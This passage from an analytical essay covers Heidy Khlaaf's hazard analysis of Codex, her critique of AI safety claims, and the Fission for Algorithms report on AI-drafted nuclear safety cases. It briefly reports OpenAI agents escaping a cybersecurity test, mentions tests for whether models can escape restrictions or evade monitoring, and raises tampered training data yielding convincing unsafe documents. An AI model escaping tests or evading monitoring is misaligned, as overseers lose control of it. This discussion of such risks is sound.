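At OpenAI, Khlaaf led the safety evaluation of Codex, a language model trained to write computer code. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022), published after she had left, describes the method. A hazard analysis identifies how a system could cause harm and estimates how severe and how likely each harm is. It can supply evidence for a safety case but is not one itself.

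Engineers who analyse the hazards of a valve or an autopilot already know roughly what it can do and how it fails. Nobody knew this about Codex, so Khlaaf and colleagues first tested its capabilities. Existing measures mostly assessed the code a program produced, for instance by counting the possible paths through it. Khlaaf and colleagues instead graded the difficulty of the request, using categories from formal specification, the practice of stating mathematically what a program must do.

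Codex gave encouraging results on tasks with two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It could follow a simple rule such as never dividing by zero, but it failed tasks that required several processes to run at once and coordinate. It worked best on problems that fitted into a single function or module, and it could not handle the requirements for a whole aircraft. Changing one word in a request often determined whether the code was right. These results are for a 2021 model, and later models can do far more.

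Next, the team listed hazards from six sources:

- the uses people might make of the model
- alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches the user's intentions
- the design of the product around it
- law and regulation
- defence and security
- effects on the economy and the environment

One alignment hazard was that Codex, given buggy code, might continue it with more bugs. A design hazard was that programmers might trust the model so much that they stopped checking its work, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel".

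The team then rated each hazard for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The two ratings together determined what the company should do:

| Combined rating | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Unacceptable: stop operations and correct the problem immediately |
| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Undesirable: senior managers accept or reject the risk |
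| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Acceptable after management review |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Acceptable without review |

Khlaaf and colleagues had too little data to calculate probabilities, so they estimated them from the capability tests. They considered, for example, whether hostile groups could use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems. Such systems could kill people, but Codex was not capable enough to produce them, so the team rated the hazard 1E. If a better model raised the probability from "improbable" to "occasional", the rating would become 1C and the company would have to stop operations. The team therefore proposed testing throughout the product's life.

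In the last step, the team chose mitigations and rated each hazard again. It recommended the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which weighs the benefit of each safeguard against its cost. The bug hazard started at 2B, which is unacceptable. Security tools, clearer documentation and training the model not to make malicious suggestions would reduce it to 2C, leaving the decision to senior managers. The team also lowered the weapons hazard from 1E to 3E based on limits on use, but this is less convincing because such limits would normally make harm less likely, not less severe.

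The rating scales, the combined index and the principle for choosing safeguards all came from safety engineering. The systematic testing of capabilities before the risk assessment was new, as was a broader definition of harm. Khlaaf and colleagues judged the standard severity categories insufficient for language models, so they added discrimination, manipulation, radicalisation and serious errors of judgement, such as those that deny someone an important service.

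The AI Now Institute, which employs Khlaaf, describes the framework in its biography of her as "now a de facto methodology used across AI labs", but cites no evidence there. The large AI companies do test their models' capabilities and link safeguards to the results, though they could have developed that practice without the framework.

### Her criticism of AI companies

Khlaaf argues that AI companies use the terms of safety engineering without meeting its standards. In March 2023 she complained on social media about the "rampant co-opting and misuse" of terms such as "safety" and "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Safety engineers judge a system for a particular use, so a language model's score on a general test is little evidence that a hospital or an army can rely on it. In *Computer Says Kill*, a podcast episode from Computer Says Maybe, she argued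 that the industry was narrowing an established field to suit its products. She also told Field (2025), in *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, that leading companies were far too cavalier about using generative AI where the risks are high.

She is equally critical of warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. In September 2026 she called them "fear-mongering" and told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable, according to the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*. She was more worried about unreliable AI in life-or-death settings. In an article for *Nature* that month, she called for independent oversight and meaningful penalties like those in aviation and banking.

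When OpenAI's agents escaped from a cyber-security test, Khlaaf blamed the company for neglecting "very basic engineering practices". In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she said that attributing intent to the models let OpenAI avoid responsibility and made its products seem more powerful.

Defenders of the companies' approach argue that the companies understood their own systems best and that conventional regulation could not keep up. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* calls this case reasonable. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American AI companies promised to follow frameworks that require specific safeguards once a model reaches a set level of risk. Legislators in California and New York later built on those frameworks. The risk thresholds resemble the decision table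 in the Codex analysis, and this similarity partly answers the charge that the companies have abandoned engineering methods. Khlaaf's demand for outside control is still not met, because a company that sets its own thresholds can also relax them.

Some prominent researchers also take the extinction warnings seriously. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who used to work on alignment at OpenAI, sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

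Khlaaf's demand for falsifiable claims is a good reason to reject vague predictions, but safety engineers also have to consider accidents that have never happened. Her own team rated the danger of weapons built with Codex by testing for the abilities needed to build them. Researchers can study loss of control in a similar way, such as by testing whether a model can escape its restrictions or evade monitoring. These tests can show whether a disaster could happen in a particular way, but they cannot give a reliable probability of extinction.

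### The partners and Philippa Ryan after the sale

Guerra and Bloomfield both took senior positions at NCC. Guerra was probably still there in 2023. The AI Now Institute credits her with leading the nuclear industry's first AI sandbox project, for which Adelard wrote the mock safety cases that year.

In 2025 she set up Themistoclea, where she is chief executive, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering. The company develops assurance frameworks for industries where failures have especially serious consequences. This is close to Adelard's business, so the two firms may compete for work. Her expertise covers nuclear safety, AI governance and the regulation of digital infrastructure. She has also become an adviser to AI Now and works with the International Atomic Energy Agency on the safe use of AI. Neither the academy nor AI Now names a co-founder of Themistoclea or says when or why she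 left NCC.

Bloomfield is still a professor at City, now called City St George's, University of London. Its entry for him, *Robin Bloomfield*, gives his dates at Adelard as "1987 - present" and lists an Adelard email address. This is weak evidence that he still works there, because the entry calls the firm Adelard LLP, its name before the sale, and does not mention NCC. He has continued the research he began at Adelard. In 2024 he and John Rushby published a chapter on confidence in Assurance 2.0 cases, the problem they had left unsettled in 2020.

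Neither Bloomfield nor Philippa Ryan, another author of the Dstl report, co-wrote Adelard's 2026 reports for the nuclear regulator. That does not show that either had left, since a consultancy assigns different people to different projects.

### *Fission for Algorithms*

Guerra and Khlaaf worked together again on *Fission for Algorithms*, a report that AI Now published in November 2025. The report criticised three ways of speeding up nuclear power to supply AI data centres: relaxing radiation rules, relying on new types of reactor and using generative AI to write licensing documents. The last is directly relevant to Adelard's business, because a British nuclear operator needs a safety case to get and keep its licence.

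Supporters of AI-written documents want to reduce delays. Nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years, and Microsoft called licensing "the single biggest bottleneck" for new ones. A model trained on past applications could write a first draft for engineers to correct. Lloyd's Register is working with Microsoft on such a system for nuclear technology at sea, and Westinghouse has trained a model on its own nuclear data. Microsoft also argued that this approach could serve regulators in several countries if training data existed for each.

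Guerra and Khlaaf replied that this misunderstands the purpose of licensing. British principles require an operator to show that it understands and controls its plant's hazards. Engineers gain this understanding by working out what could go wrong, comparing designs and defending their choices, and the documents record the result.

Suppose a model drafts a safety case using documents from an older plant, where two backup pumps had separate power supplies. The new plant's pumps share one supply, but the draft repeats the claim that the pumps are independent. A reviewer reading a fluent draft could miss the problem, while an engineer who had to work out the argument would probably find it by tracing the power supplies.

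Guerra and Khlaaf expected reviewers to miss such errors because people tend to trust automated output. Checking thoroughly enough to overcome this tendency could take longer than writing the document without AI. They cited a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. The study is indirect evidence, because it tested programmers rather than licensing engineers and used tools from early 2025.

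They also cited an OpenAI study in which GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude each answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and contrasted this with the 95–99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. The comparison is weak because a safety system's reliability is the chance that it works when needed, not the share of questions it answers correctly. The questions also tested what the models could recall, whereas a drafting tool could consult the plant's documents. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones are much stronger. The argument about understanding, by contrast, would still apply if the drafts contained very few errors.

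In a more relevant 2025 review, NASA researchers Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman found no substantiated evidence that language models could properly generate the arguments in safety cases. They also found no studies comparing the costs of different methods or examining how automation affects the people supervising it. Their findings undermine confident claims that AI will save time, but Guerra and Khlaaf also lack direct evidence that it will take longer.

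Security was a further objection. Someone who tampered with a model or its training data could make it produce convincing documents for an unsafe plant. A model trained on confidential reactor designs or information about enriching uranium could also leak details useful for making nuclear weapons. Buyers of commercial models would struggle to rule this out because they usually cannot trace all the data and labour that went into the models.

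These objections are strongest when AI writes the safety argument itself, and weaker when a program only finds an old document or checks whether a table is complete, as long as it runs securely and an engineer can easily verify the result. Adelard took a more favourable view four months later, when it suggested to the nuclear regulator that a chat program for safety documents could be among the first uses of AI.

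### Whether the sale drove people out

The sale cannot explain Khlaaf's departure, which came more than a year earlier.

Guerra left after the sale, but the dates do not suggest a quick or angry exit. She seems to have stayed for at least a year, and her new company started about three years after the purchase. NCC had finished paying for Adelard long before then, so she no longer had money at stake. The sale may have helped her start again by giving her money and releasing her from the partnership. She may also have disliked working for a large company, but no public statement by her or NCC supports this.

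Other staff stayed. Peter Bishop was still Adelard's chief scientist in September 2022, when he presented a paper on smart devices in the nuclear industry. Gareth Fletcher and Luke Hinde, who had joined before the sale, were still writing for Adelard in 2026. There is no documented departure date for either Bloomfield or Ryan to compare with the date of the sale.
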